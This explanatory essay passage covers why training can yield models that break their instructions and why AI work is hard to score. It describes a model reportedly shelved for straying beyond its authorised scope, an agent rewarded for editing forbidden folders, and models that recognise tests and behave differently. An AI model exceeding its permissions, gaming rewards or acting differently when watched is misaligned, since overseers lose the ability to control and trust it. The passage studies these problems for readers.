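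### Training a model to do what people want

A training run can be stable, lower the loss as predicted and still produce a model that its developer won't release. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the finished model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Training improves only what the loss or reward measures. Suppose an agent has permission to edit only one folder, and its reward depends only on whether a program passes its tests. If editing other folders raises the pass rate from 60% to 70%, training will make such edits more common. A penalty helps if the scoring program detects every forbidden edit, but if it misses some, training will favour those.

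Making models larger doesn't remove this problem and could make it harder to detect. Pachocki expects that as losses fall, the main current methods of auditing models' behaviour will work less well and models will recognise more often that they are being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. Engineers can forecast a large model's loss from smaller ones, but they have no similarly reliable way to predict whether it will stay within its instructions.

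OpenAI's tests did find the problem before release. The company then released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). OpenAI evidently considered the later model acceptable, but it may not have been able to predict which version would be. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, found GPT-6.2 more intelligent but worse in many practical ways. That is one user's opinion, but it fits the general point that a lower loss doesn't guarantee a more useful model.

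### Scoring work that people can't judge

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and some tasks beyond human ability are easy to score. Checking a proof, for example, can be much easier than finding it, as with problems in NP. The reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis is written in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. The first version had 17.4 million lines, far more than any person could check by hand, and Anthropic later cut it to 76,000.

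Most work has no such checker. A research direction may take years to prove right or wrong, and a company can't rerun the same year with a different strategy to see whether it would have done better. Training that waits for these results gets very few scores, and the long attempts already require a lot of computation.

Alternatively, people can judge the work immediately, but training then reinforces their mistakes. Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a problem too hard for its judges, and 10 are right. The judges accept 9 of the right answers, but also 18 of the 90 wrong ones because they sound convincing. Training makes all 27 accepted answers more likely, and two-thirds of them are wrong. Better judges would reduce this share, but a more capable model may also make more convincing mistakes.

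People can't supply enough judgements to cover much of the training either. If 10,000 people each made one judgement every 10 seconds for a 2,000-hour working year, they would produce 7.2 billion judgements, or one for every 280,000 tokens in the brain-sized run. Dewey also concluded in 2021 that direct human feedback could cover only a tiny fraction of the data in very large runs.

Developers can get enough judgments by using other models as judges, but they would need some way to know that those judgments are right where people can't tell. In METR's November tests, models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, so they would currently be less reliable judges of that kind of work.
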